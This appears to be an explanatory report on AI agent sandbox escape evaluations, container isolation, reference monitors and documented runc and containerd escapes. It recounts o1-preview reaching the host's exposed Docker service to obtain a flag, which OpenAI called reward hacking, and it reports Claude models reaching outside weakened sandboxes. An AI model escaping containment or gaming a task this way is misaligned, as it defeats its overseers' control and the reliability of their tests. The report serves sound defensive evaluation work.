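# Defining and verifying containment boundaries in AI agent escape evaluations

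## What escape evaluations test and how they can mislead

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, usually including one that lets it run commands on a computer. Organisations that test agents run these commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, machines and networks the commands can reach. An escape evaluation tests whether the agent can get out of the sandbox. The evaluator places a target outside the sandbox and records whether the agent obtains it from inside.

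The result of an escape evaluation is a yes or no on whether the agent escaped, and either answer can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### How an agent runs in a test

The model normally runs outside the sandbox, usually on its provider's servers, and produces text. A separate program, the harness, gives it the task, reads its replies, runs the commands they contain and scores the result. One widely shared harness is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in.

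Those commands often run in a container, a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine, called the host. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), written for the US standards agency, explains that a container includes the files and libraries its program needs but relies on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, for everything else. Because the containers on a host share its kernel, a flaw in the kernel or an overly broad permission can expose the host to a process that should see only its own container.

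A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than a container does. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which software and processor features keep separate from the physical machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a container alone is generally not a strong security boundary, and that a virtual machine should be the bare minimum. Evaluators who expect an agent to break out therefore put the container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine is then the container's host, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

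| Part of the nested layout | Role in the test |
|---|---|
| Model | Writes replies and asks for commands, normally from its provider's servers |
| Harness | Gives the model its task, sends its commands into the container, scores the result |
| Container | Runs the commands; the agent starts here |
| Host | Runs the container; in this layout it is a virtual machine |
| Outer machine | Runs the virtual machine, and often the harness too |
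| Network | Links these parts to one another and possibly to the internet |

Two barriers separate the agent from the outer machine: one between the container and its host, and one between the virtual machine and the hardware it runs on. If egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) can reach the internet, the agent can act on distant systems without breaching either barrier. UK AISI therefore grades isolation on three separate axes, since a sandbox can be strict on one and lax on another: which tools the model has, how well the host is protected from it, and what it can reach over the network.

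An agent can still have internet access when its container's network is cut off. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the current Inspect documentation, warns that this restriction affects only processes inside the container. A tool's code runs in the harness, and only the work it hands over to the container runs there, so a web-search tool still works.

### Why evaluators confine agents and then test the confinement

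An agent under test runs commands that no person wrote or checked. Its evaluators cannot easily predict which tools it will need, how well it will use them or whether it will pursue goals of its own. UK AISI said its main current concern was accidental damage to infrastructure, which would justify a sandbox even for an agent with no inclination to escape.

Testing the sandbox itself becomes worthwhile once the agent might be able to escape it. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives this as the reason for building SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark of container escapes. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, written for Anthropic, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) add that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things once outside.

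Most escape evaluations are scored like capture-the-flag hacking contests, in which the goal is to recover a piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system (OpenAI's system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, 2024). In an escape evaluation, the flag is outside the boundary, for instance in a file on the host, and the harness checks whether the agent's submission matches it.

Checking for a matching flag makes scoring easy and objective, but a match shows only that the agent obtained the flag, not how. OpenAI noted that most of the solutions its two models found to contest challenges were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one worked. Such shortcuts are legitimate in a contest, but in a test of a particular skill, an agent that takes one can score without demonstrating that skill.

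### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can exploit a certain flaw in container software. She installs the flawed version and puts the flag in a folder on the host, unaware that the folder is still shared with the container from a colleague's debugging a week earlier. The agent lists the files it can see, opens the one with the flag and submits the text. The harness records an escape, and the evaluator reports that the model can exploit the flaw, although it only read a file in the shared folder.

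In this case, the evaluator mistakes a flaw in the setup for skill in the agent. She also leaves the flaw in place, because she believes she has learned something about the model and sees no reason to inspect the sandbox.

Ordinary software makes this sort of mistake easy. By default, Inspect generates a configuration that gives containers in Docker, a common container system, no network access. UK AISI warns that a custom configuration replaces the generated one instead of adding to it. Docker's own default allows outbound internet traffic, so an evaluator who writes a custom file only to change a memory limit can give the agent internet access without noticing. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) discloses a similar incident, in which a misconfiguration gave models internet access during a test although their instructions ruled it out.

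Now suppose a second evaluator builds the same test without the stray folder, but his installation script fetches the latest version of the container software, which fixes the flaw. The container starts and the flag is in place, but the agent works for hours and finds nothing. He tries nine more models, which all score zero, and reports that no current model can exploit the flaw. Some of them may well be able to, but the task was impossible because the flaw had already been fixed.

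This opposite mistake, in which a broken task hides a skill the model has, is probably harder to catch. A zero on a hard task looks normal, so people are less likely to read the record of the run than they are after a surprising success. This mistake is also the more dangerous of the two if a developer relies on the result and gives a capable model a weak sandbox.

An evaluator also can't count on a large set of tasks to cancel out the errors. Suppose a model has the skill to solve four of ten tasks, but one of those four is broken and one of the other six gives the flag away. The model still scores four out of ten, which matches its skill, but one success and one failure are misleading. Rerunning the evaluation would reproduce both errors because the faults are in the environment.

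### Can it escape, does it try, does the environment hold?

News that an AI "escaped" can mean that the agent could get out, that it chose to use a way out, or that the sandbox was defective. A test that shows whether one of these is true may not show whether the others are.

The straightforward way to test an agent's capability to escape is to tell it to escape. In SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues tell the agent that it is in a container and that its objective is to get out, but not which weakness they have planted. A success shows that the model can escape when it is asked to and a weakness exists, but not how often it would try unasked.

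*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 framework for deploying agents across organisations, separates capability from propensity, the tendency to perform an action under the conditions of actual use. It also gives a reason why evaluators so often settle for measuring capability. Propensity depends on circumstances, so the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will meet, the less they can learn from a propensity test.

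Anthropic's Siren evaluation tries to measure propensity. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the job. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but after doing so they misbehaved far less often than earlier models had. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. The scenarios are designed to be tempting, so these rates don't predict how models will behave in everyday work. The size of the reduction may be more informative, because explaining the rules to a model can change its behaviour without making it less able to break them.

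Containment is a property of the environment's configuration. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of evaluation containment, argues that a benchmark score records performance under fixed conditions and gives no information about containment. He treats the evaluation environment as part of the security boundary that needs testing. A weak agent, or one that doesn't look for a way out, may stay inside even when the environment is unsecured. A strong agent's failed escape attempt is better evidence, but it shows only that the barriers stopped that agent on that occasion.

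A score of zero on an escape test is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have lacked the skill or declined to try, or there may have been no way out.

### From the confinement problem to o1

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He called constraining the program in this way the confinement problem.

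Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as the program writing the data to a file that its owner can read. Less obviously, the program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program running at the same time picks up a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson sorted the possibilities into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all.

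Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because it would have to cover requests to the operating system, since even innocent-looking ones can carry a message. He instead proposed trusting the operating system's supervisor to block every channel, once someone had listed them all. He conceded that a rigorous way to find every channel was unlikely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity.

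Lampson worried about a program leaking data to an accomplice, whereas an escape evaluation tests whether an agent can gain access to something off limits. In both cases, a claim that a sandbox is closed covers only the ways out that somebody checked. Lampson's remark that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint on it while it runs also applies to agents, so nobody can establish confinement by studying the model alone.

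In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) extended the problem to artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability at most cognitive tasks. They assumed such a system might have a motive to falsify its own tests. They saw containment as a tool for testing and developing the system while researchers worked on making it safe in other ways, not as a long-term solution to AI safety.

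They divided the work into seven subproblems:

- modelling the threat
- trading security against usability
- choosing concrete mechanisms
- managing sensitive information
- human factors
- tripwires, which shut the system down when they detect an anomaly
- graceful degradation, meaning that one failure should not bring down everything

They also graded containment by how much inconvenience researchers would accept. Light containment is convenient and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or live outside supervision. Heavy containment is for a superintelligent system and might restrict its output to a handful of yes-or-no answers. On this scale, the nested layout above counts as light.

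Much of the threat model in Babcock and colleagues' paper is speculative, but its engineering argument rests on documented security flaws. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They concluded that a container for AI should combine several dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection, so that a bug in one mechanism would not compromise the whole container. They also noted that disconnecting the network is not enough, because it does not protect the integrity of the test or the systems that monitor it.

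In September 2024, OpenAI published a case in which several of these difficulties occurred in a single run. The model was a version of o1-preview without the released version's safety training. Its task was a capture-the-flag challenge that required it to find and exploit a vulnerability in software running in another container. OpenAI's criteria for choosing challenges included a working task environment, but a bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept the target container from starting.

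The model could not connect to its target, so it searched the network for it. Instead, it found the host's Docker service, which starts and manages containers and which a misconfiguration had left accessible. Through that service, the model located the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When the repair failed, it used the service to start a modified copy of the container and read the flag from the copy's output.

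OpenAI described this as "reward hacking", in which a model finds an easier way to its goal when a task is underspecified or bugs have made it impossible. The company called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expects from models. It also said the behaviour showed key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking, the idea that agents with very different goals all tend to gather resources. The model had pursued the goal it was given and, when that proved impossible, gained access to the host and used it. OpenAI said its infrastructure did not rely on the separation between container and host, or on the virtual machine, for security and had remained secure as designed.

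This run contains both errors. The task as designed was unsolvable, so a model that stopped at the missing container would have scored zero regardless of its skill. The misconfiguration then made the flag obtainable by another route, and a harness that checked only the flag string would have recorded a successful exploit of a vulnerability the model never reached.

The case is weak evidence that the model can break container isolation, because the service was exposed. It is better evidence of what the model would try, because nobody had asked it to leave its container and it turned to the host only after the intended route had failed. Whether the environment held depends on which boundary is meant. The container network was misconfigured, but the protection that OpenAI says it relied on stayed intact. Marchand and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for building their benchmark and describe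 it more starkly, as a model discovering a misconfigured service and exploiting it to read protected files. Their account is also accurate, but it omits the broken task that led to the episode.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), which covers the full o1 model, reports in one sentence that, on its cybersecurity tasks, the company had not observed the reward hacking it had seen with o1-preview. It does not say whether the model had changed or someone had repaired the test environment.

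## The reference monitor and its three requirements

The o1-preview model reached its host through a service that a misconfiguration had left open. To judge how serious such a gap is, an evaluator needs a standard for sound barriers. Computer security has had one, the reference monitor, since 1972. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access by a program to a resource, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

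### A malicious user with a legitimate account

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Separate machines for each level of secrecy were expensive, and a panel of experts thought that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40%. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concluded that existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little against what the panel called a malicious user, who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the operating system.

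An agent in a sandbox starts from the same position. Marchand and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to break in to run code in its container, because its developers let it do so. The defence has to work against a program already running on the machine.

Anderson described such a machine in terms of subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can access something else, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access, such as a file, a device or a region of memory. The authorised accesses form a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted operations. An agent's row might contain "read, write" in the column for its working folder and nothing in the column for the host's password file.

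The reference monitor checks every attempted access against this table and allows or refuses it. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it. He required the mechanism to be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

### What fails without each requirement

If some accesses bypass the check, an attacker needs to find only one of them. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware compared each memory address a program used with the limits of that program's own area. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and the machine suspended the comparison while most of the operating system ran. A user who could trick the operating system into accessing the wrong memory would bypass the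 check. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamperproof and small enough to analyse.

A reference monitor fails if an attacker can alter it. A program that can edit the table of authorised accesses can grant itself any access, and the monitor will then correctly enforce the attacker's policy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes how attackers of the time did this. They looked for a flaw that gave them the operating system's powers, then used those to replace parts of the system or get at the file listing its users and passwords.

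The size requirement exists because the other two are claims about everything a program could ever do, and someone has to establish that they are true. GCOS III would fail this requirement even if the whole operating system were counted as the reference validation mechanism, so that nothing bypassed it. Anderson pointed out that the mechanism would then have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. In his second volume, he goes further and requires that people be able to prove the mechanism is correct.

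Testing alone cannot establish that a system is secure. The Air Force and others had hired "tiger teams" to attack their systems, and every team that Anderson knew of had succeeded. He wrote that even if a team had failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depended so heavily on who was on the team. Likewise, if the agent stays inside during an escape evaluation, the security of the containment boundary is still unknown.

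A long record of trouble-free use is also weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that normal use does not reveal errors that open unwanted access paths, because it rarely includes attempts at improper access. A sandbox may run thousands of coding tasks without incident despite having an open route to the host, because no agent has looked for one.

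### Complete mediation and the trusted computing base

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, one of their eight design principles for protecting information, spells out what Anderson's "always invoked" requirement implies. A system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

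That last warning still applies to agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of the systems in which agents run commands. One of them describes PORTICO, a system that addresses "lingering authority", in which an agent gets permission for one part of a task and keeps it after that part is over. PORTICO issues permissions that expire and revokes them as soon as the subtask ends.

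Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. In a test Rashidi reports, a pipeline called ShellSieve had a language model propose ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, then ran the proposals in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

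The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into a formal standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Its central term is the trusted computing base, which means all the hardware, firmware and software that enforcement of the security policy depends on. A flaw in the base may break the whole policy, but components outside it can be faulty or hostile without breaking the policy.

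The trusted computing base depends on the boundary. For the boundary between a container and its host, it includes the host's kernel, the software that sets up the container, and any management service that can change the container's permissions. For the boundary around a virtual machine, it includes the processor and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines. It doesn't include the container's kernel, because this outer boundary is supposed to hold even if the agent controls that kernel. The harness is easy to forget, but it also belongs to the trusted computing base because it acts on text that the agent produces, and a bug in it can let the agent cross a boundary that the kernel and hypervisor are enforcing correctly.

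The Department of Defense chose the broader term "trusted computing base" partly because many systems had no small, separate security mechanism. It sorted systems into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). Each candidate needed a stated policy and a convincing argument that its mechanism was tamperproof and always invoked. When the trusted computing base was too large to analyse thoroughly, evaluators had to rely on test results. Such a system could reach only the lower classes, because no test of a system that complex can be exhaustive.

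The testing guidelines required a division C team to devise at least five attempts of its own to get round the system's defences and to spend at least 20 hours on hands-on testing. For division A, which was for better-designed systems, the minimum rose to 25 attempts and 50 hours for each team member, and the team also had to study the design much more closely.

Anderson's wording survives almost intact in a current US standard, NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems. Control AC-25, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, calls for a reference monitor with the same three properties and leaves the organisation to specify which access control policies the monitor enforces. NIST includes AC-25 in none of its low, moderate or high baselines, the sets of controls organisations normally start from, so an organisation has to choose to add it. The accompanying guidance,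 in Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, shortens the size requirement to the word "verifiable".

Some recent designs place a reference monitor around an agent's tools as well as around its operating system. FORGE, which Rashidi describes, states its policy in a formal logic language and uses a monitor to enforce it, whereas many agents rely only on instructions in their prompt. The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call before it runs. With a strict policy, it cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. Its developers assumed that nobody had compromised the checking software, so their experiment did not test the tamperproof requirement.

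### How an ordinary container does its checking

Container software on Linux asks the kernel to start a process and apply several separate restrictions to it, because the kernel has no single mechanism called a container. *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (Grattafiori, 2016) names most of the kernel features involved. Container software also commonly adds a filter called seccomp.

| Kernel feature | What it controls |
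|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes and network connections a process can see |
| Control groups | How much memory, processor time and other resources it can use |
| Capabilities | Which of the administrator's special powers it holds |
| Mandatory access control | Which resources it may use, under rules it cannot change |
| Seccomp | Which requests it may make to the kernel |
| User namespaces | What rights the container's administrator has outside the container |

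In Anderson's terms, the subjects are processes and the objects are mostly files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* explains that a process requests access by making a system call to the operating system, whose kernel grants or denies the request.

Some mechanisms in the table are not checks in the strict sense. Namespaces work mainly by hiding resources. A process in a container normally cannot open the host's password file because no path it can name leads there. This protects the file well unless the process gets a working reference to a location outside the container, as it could through a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. Control groups limit resource use. Lecture notes from Rutgers University observe that access controls cover files and devices but do not stop a program from using up the processor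 or the memory.

Container software developers disagree about which of these features security depends on. iVision's *Most important container security setting* compares the advice of Docker and LXC, an older container system, on whether a container should have its own user namespace and whether its processes should run as the administrator. Three of the four combinations satisfy Docker's guidance, but only two satisfy LXC's. LXC's developers consider a container safe by design when its administrator is an unprivileged user outside it. They treat mandatory access control, seccomp and capabilities as extra layers that may help if the kernel has a flaw. An evaluator who writes only "the agent ran in a container" therefore omits much of what a reader needs to judge the barrier.

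### How the shared kernel fares

The kernel meets the requirement of always being invoked fairly well. A process cannot open a file or a network connection without a system call, so the kernel can check every such request. But it may not apply the right check, because the restrictions in the table are separate features that cover different resources, and an operator can turn many of them off with a single setting, such as Docker's privileged mode. Kernel code also runs with full access to memory, much as GCOS III did, so a bug in how it handles a permitted request can lead to an access that no check covers.

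The kernel's resistance to tampering is weaker than it looks. The processor prevents ordinary processes from writing to the kernel's memory, which holds the records of what each process may do. But if a flaw in a part of the kernel unrelated to access control lets a process write there, the process may be able to rewrite its own permissions. A single flaw of this kind can defeat the isolation of every container on the host.

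Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to minimize what all users share and depend on. If a function could go in either the shared operating system or a library that each user could replace, they recommended the library. Containers follow this advice for libraries, since each container has its own, but they share the host's entire kernel.

A general-purpose Linux kernel fails the size requirement because nobody can analyse it completely, and an agent in a container can send requests to a large part of it. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*, by the security blogger raesene (2022), discusses payment card industry guidance that lists this exposure as a threat. By default, Linux containers expose a large attack surface (the code that an attacker can reach and probe) through the kernel they share.

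### Stronger kinds of isolation

Virtual machines give each sandbox its own kernel, which reduces the dependence on a shared one. An agent that takes over its sandbox's kernel controls only its own virtual machine, according to the Rutgers notes, and must still defeat the hypervisor to get further. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used security references, considers containers weaker isolation than virtual machines because a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor.

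Besides a new secure operating system, Anderson's panel had already proposed a small control program that would give each user a virtual machine, on the model of IBM's VM/370. The panel worried that users might not be able to share enough data. That matters less in an agent evaluation, where separation is the purpose, but every shared folder or network connection that the evaluator adds for convenience reduces that separation.

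Two newer designs try to provide stronger isolation with less overhead. Google's gVisor places a substitute kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself, and makes fewer kinds of requests to the host kernel. Some software runs more slowly on gVisor or not at all. Amazon's Firecracker runs very small virtual machines that start quickly and simulate only a few devices, which leaves an attacker less code to probe. Marchand and colleagues say that the largest AI model providers typically use designs like these, whereas much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. Results from an agent in a standard Docker container therefore may not apply to a large provider's systems, or vice versa.

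Wheeler (2014), in *Cloud Security*, compares user accounts, containers, virtual machines and physically separate machines. With gVisor added and Firecracker counted as a virtual machine, the range looks like this:

| Isolation | Kernel that answers the agent's requests | What the agent must get past |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The host's | File and process permissions, or the host's kernel |
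| Ordinary container | The host's | The container's restrictions, or the host's kernel |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute, then the restrictions on that program or the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor and the devices it simulates |
| Separate physical machine | Its own | The network and anything else the machines share |

Moving down the table reduces the amount of shared code that separates the agent from everything else. It does not prove that the remaining code is correct or protect against an open path such as an unrestricted internet connection.

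The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws the line between containers and virtual machines by calling a virtual machine the bare minimum, which leaves open whether one is enough for a given agent. In a passage that raesene quotes, Microsoft states outright that Windows containers provide a security boundary when isolated by a hypervisor, but not when isolated only as processes.

*How GOV.UK PaaS meets the NCSC Cloud Security Principles*, an account of a UK government hosting platform, lists containers under "separation between users". According to *Cloud security guidance separation*, an older UK government document, the strength of separation needed depends on who shares the system. Weak assurance may be enough when all the users are well known and low risk, but an organisation that processes untrusted or very sensitive data may need more. An agent told to break out belongs at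 the untrusted end of that scale.

### What a perfect monitor would still miss

A reference monitor enforces the policy it is given, including any mistakes in it. When the evaluator in the earlier example forgot about the folder her colleague had shared with the container, the agent's attempt to read the flag went through the kernel like any other request. The kernel opened the file because the configuration permitted it. The result would have been the same even if all three requirements had been met.

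Researchers have paid little attention to errors in writing the policy. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumed an honest policy author and left such errors unaddressed. He also cites measurements in which agents under realistic prompting took harmless actions outside the scope of their task at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers he reviewed dealt with these actions. A monitor could refuse them only if someone had first written the task's scope as rules that a machine can check.

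A second limit is that a monitor checking each access separately can miss indirect access through a service the policy allows. Suppose a sandbox blocks all egress except to a software package server, which can itself reach the internet. If the server fetches whatever it is asked for, the agent can use it to contact sites the policy was meant to rule out. The monitor would allow this because the policy permits both the agent's connection to the server and the server's connection to the internet.

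Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. The deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and uses that authority on the caller's behalf without being able to tell whether it should. Anderson's second volume had described the conditions for it 16 years earlier, when operating-system services in most systems could not tell who had called them and so could not judge whether a request was proper. Anderson wanted any service that acts for a user to have only that user's permissions. The same problem arises when agents delegate work to one another. SEAgent, another system in Rashidi's survey, tracks information flow between agents and tools so that an agent cannot gain extra privileges by asking a more privileged agent to act for it.

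A third limit is covert channels, the unintended routes for leaking data that Lampson described. The Department of Defense divided them into storage channels, in which one process changes something that another can read, and timing channels, such as Lampson's example of signalling through changes in speed. Each step can be an authorised access on its own, so a monitor would not block it.

The Department of Defense graded covert channels by speed because it did not expect anyone to remove them all. It considered rates above 100 bits per second high, since many terminals of the day ran at about that speed, and rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems to be able to record the use of channels that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. These thresholds suit large files better than short secrets. At one bit per second, a 32-character password stored at eight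 bits per character would leak in a little over four minutes.

Covert channels matter less than this suggests for the standard escape test. They need a sender as well as a receiver, and the flag is in a file on the host with nothing there to transmit it. They become important when the agent holds information that must not leave the sandbox, or when an evaluator runs two agents on one machine and needs them to stay independent. Hardware side channels, which leak information through a machine's behaviour without a sender, could in principle expose a flag. Marchand and colleagues exclude them from SandboxEscapeBench, along with hypervisor escapes.

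Anderson listed further things that the reference monitor takes for granted, among them reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

### Does any real system qualify?

One objection to judging sandboxes this way is that almost nothing in everyday use meets the size requirement, and if every sandbox evaluators use fails the test, it can't help them choose. MindMesh Academy's *Trusted Computing Base, Reference Monitor, and Security Kernel*, a study guide for security exams, puts Linux at over 30 million lines of code. It gives about 10,000 for the trusted computing base of a system built on seL4, a kernel small enough to verify by mathematical proof. The Linux figure exaggerates the problem, since much of that code is drivers that a given machine never loads, but Anderson rejected GCOS III, which was a hundredth of the size. Virtual machines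 come closer to meeting the requirement but still fall short. Firecracker, for example, depends on the Linux kernel of the machine it runs on.

The objection is right about the facts, but it treats the requirements as pass-or-fail tests. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings. They wrote that a violation is "a symptom of potential trouble" and a reason to review that part of the design until someone has dealt with the trouble or shown that it doesn't matter. The Department of Defense treated the size requirement similarly, accepting systems that failed it but giving them a lower class.

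An evaluator can use the requirements to work out what kind of repair a weakness needs. If a management service answers requests from the container without checking them, those requests bypass the monitor, and closing the service fixes the problem. If the agent can edit the file that sets its own network rules, the mechanism is open to tampering, and moving the file out of the agent's reach fixes it. If the kernel is too large to analyse, no setting will make it smaller, but the evaluator can put a second barrier behind it or make a weaker claim about the first. The requirements don't measure how likely a particular agent is to find a flaw in that kernel. The evaluator has to judge that from how containers have failed in practice and from what agents do when they have a chance to escape.

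## Documented container escapes and which requirement failed

*Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* (Reeves, Tian and colleagues, 2021) attributes container escapes to three sources: a badly configured container, a bug in the Linux kernel, or a bug in the runtime, the program that sets up and starts the container. Kernel and runtime bugs normally get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a vendor advisory. A bad configuration rarely gets either, because the software worked as configured. A list of CVEs therefore omits some of the easiest ways for an agent to escape.

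### Authority the operator handed over

Docker's privileged mode removes most of the restrictions that separate a container from its host. Operators use it when a program needs direct access to hardware, or sometimes because they couldn't get the program to work otherwise. A process with administrator rights in such a container can use the host's devices, including its disks, so it can access the host's files.

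Sharing the host's control socket with a container has much the same effect. Programs use this socket to tell the container software to start, stop or change containers, so a container that manages other containers needs it. But anyone with access to the socket can also use it to start a new container with full access to the host. Docker and Kubernetes use containerd to manage containers, and its developers treat access to its socket as equivalent to administrator rights on the host.

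In both situations, the agent crosses the container-host boundary with permission. containerd's developers don't count either as a vulnerability. They say containerd's responsibility is to "grant no more privilege than the client's configuration specifies", and that a bypass is a vulnerability only if the attacker gains more privilege than that.

Their test separates granted authority, where the configuration allowed the access the agent used, from defeated enforcement, where the agent got access the configuration should have ruled out. As with the forgotten shared folder, granted authority breaks none of Anderson's requirements. There is nothing to patch, so the operator has to turn off privileged mode or stop sharing the socket.

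An agent can sometimes reach a control socket without having been granted access to it. In CVE-2020-15257, containers could reach some of containerd's internal control sockets because of how containerd had created them. The containerd developers count this as a vulnerability. An evaluator who finds that an agent used a control socket still has to determine how the agent could reach it.

The containerd developers' wider list of exclusions is less useful to an evaluator, because it also reflects who is responsible for each fix. The developers leave escapes through runc or the kernel to the maintainers of those components, and tell operators who run untrusted workloads to add stronger isolation such as gVisor. "Not a containerd vulnerability" can therefore mean that nothing failed or that another component failed.

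### A container that could overwrite its own runtime

Docker and Kubernetes use runc by default to start containers. Because runc runs with administrator rights on the host, it belongs to the trusted computing base of every container it starts. CVE-2019-5736, published in February 2019, was a mistake in how runc handled a reference to its own program file. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736* explains that a malicious container could overwrite the runc program on the host and then run any command there.

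This is a clear failure of the tamperproof requirement, since a process inside the barrier could rewrite part of the barrier. The kernel allowed the write because a container's administrator normally has the same user number as the host's administrator, who owns the file. A user namespace gives the two administrators different numbers, and Reeves and colleagues report that this would have prevented the attack.

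The maintainers fixed runc, and Docker included the fix in version 18.09.2. Some systems with the flawed code were already safe. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, SELinux, a form of mandatory access control, blocked the attack if the operator had set it to enforce its rules. Another Red Hat product kept runc on a read-only file system, where nobody could overwrite it. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether an agent could have escaped through this flaw just from knowing that the sandbox ran an old version of runc.

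Published severity ratings can also understate the risk in an agent evaluation. Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database both record that the attack requires someone else to act, which lowers its rating. Oracle's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) gives the example of a user running a command in a container that the attacker has already altered. On an ordinary server the attacker might have to wait for that, but an evaluation harness may routinely meet the condition by running a command in the container every time the agent asks for one, as SandboxEscapeBench does.

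### A reference left open

When a process opens a file or directory, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a reference it can use afterward. CVE-2024-21626 arose because runc leaked one of its own descriptors into the container it was starting. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-21626 Detail*, a new process in the container could start with its working directory on the host's file system, which gave it access to the host's files.

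This case roughly fits a failure of the always-invoked requirement. The kernel still checked ordinary file permissions, but the leaked descriptor gave the container a path to host files that its namespaces would otherwise have hidden. Nothing checked whether a process in the container should hold a reference that runc had opened for itself. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on an earlier check applies because the reference outlived the circumstances in which runc had obtained it.

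The flaw can also be classed as a failure of the tamperproof requirement, because some variants of the attack could overwrite programs on the host, with much the same result as in 2019.

The maintainers fixed the leak in runc 1.1.12. Sarai's notice to vendors (2024) included further hardening of *runc* against similar mistakes. There was good reason to expect more such mistakes. Reeves and colleagues had examined 59 CVEs published between 2016 and March 2021 in 11 runtimes, and found nine public exploits that led to an escape. All nine depended on some part of the host leaking into the container. Giving the containers their own user namespaces stopped seven of the nine.

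That is a large benefit from one setting, but the sample was small and the researchers could only test published exploits.

### Mistakes made while the container is starting

A container is particularly exposed during start-up, when the runtime still has its privileges on the host and may already be handling files that an attacker supplied. Saltzer and Schroeder included start-up among the times when access checks must hold, and two sets of flaws from 2025 show why.

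Sarai announced three more runc vulnerabilities on 5 November 2025 in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025). All three involve files through which the Linux kernel exposes its settings. Writing to some of these files can crash the host or give an attacker control of it, so runc normally prevents containers from writing to them. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains how these restrictions failed. In two of the vulnerabilities, runc attached a file to the container without checking that it was still the expected file, which could give the container write access to a kernel setting. In the third, CVE-2025-52881, an attacker could redirect runc's own writes and bypass mandatory access control.

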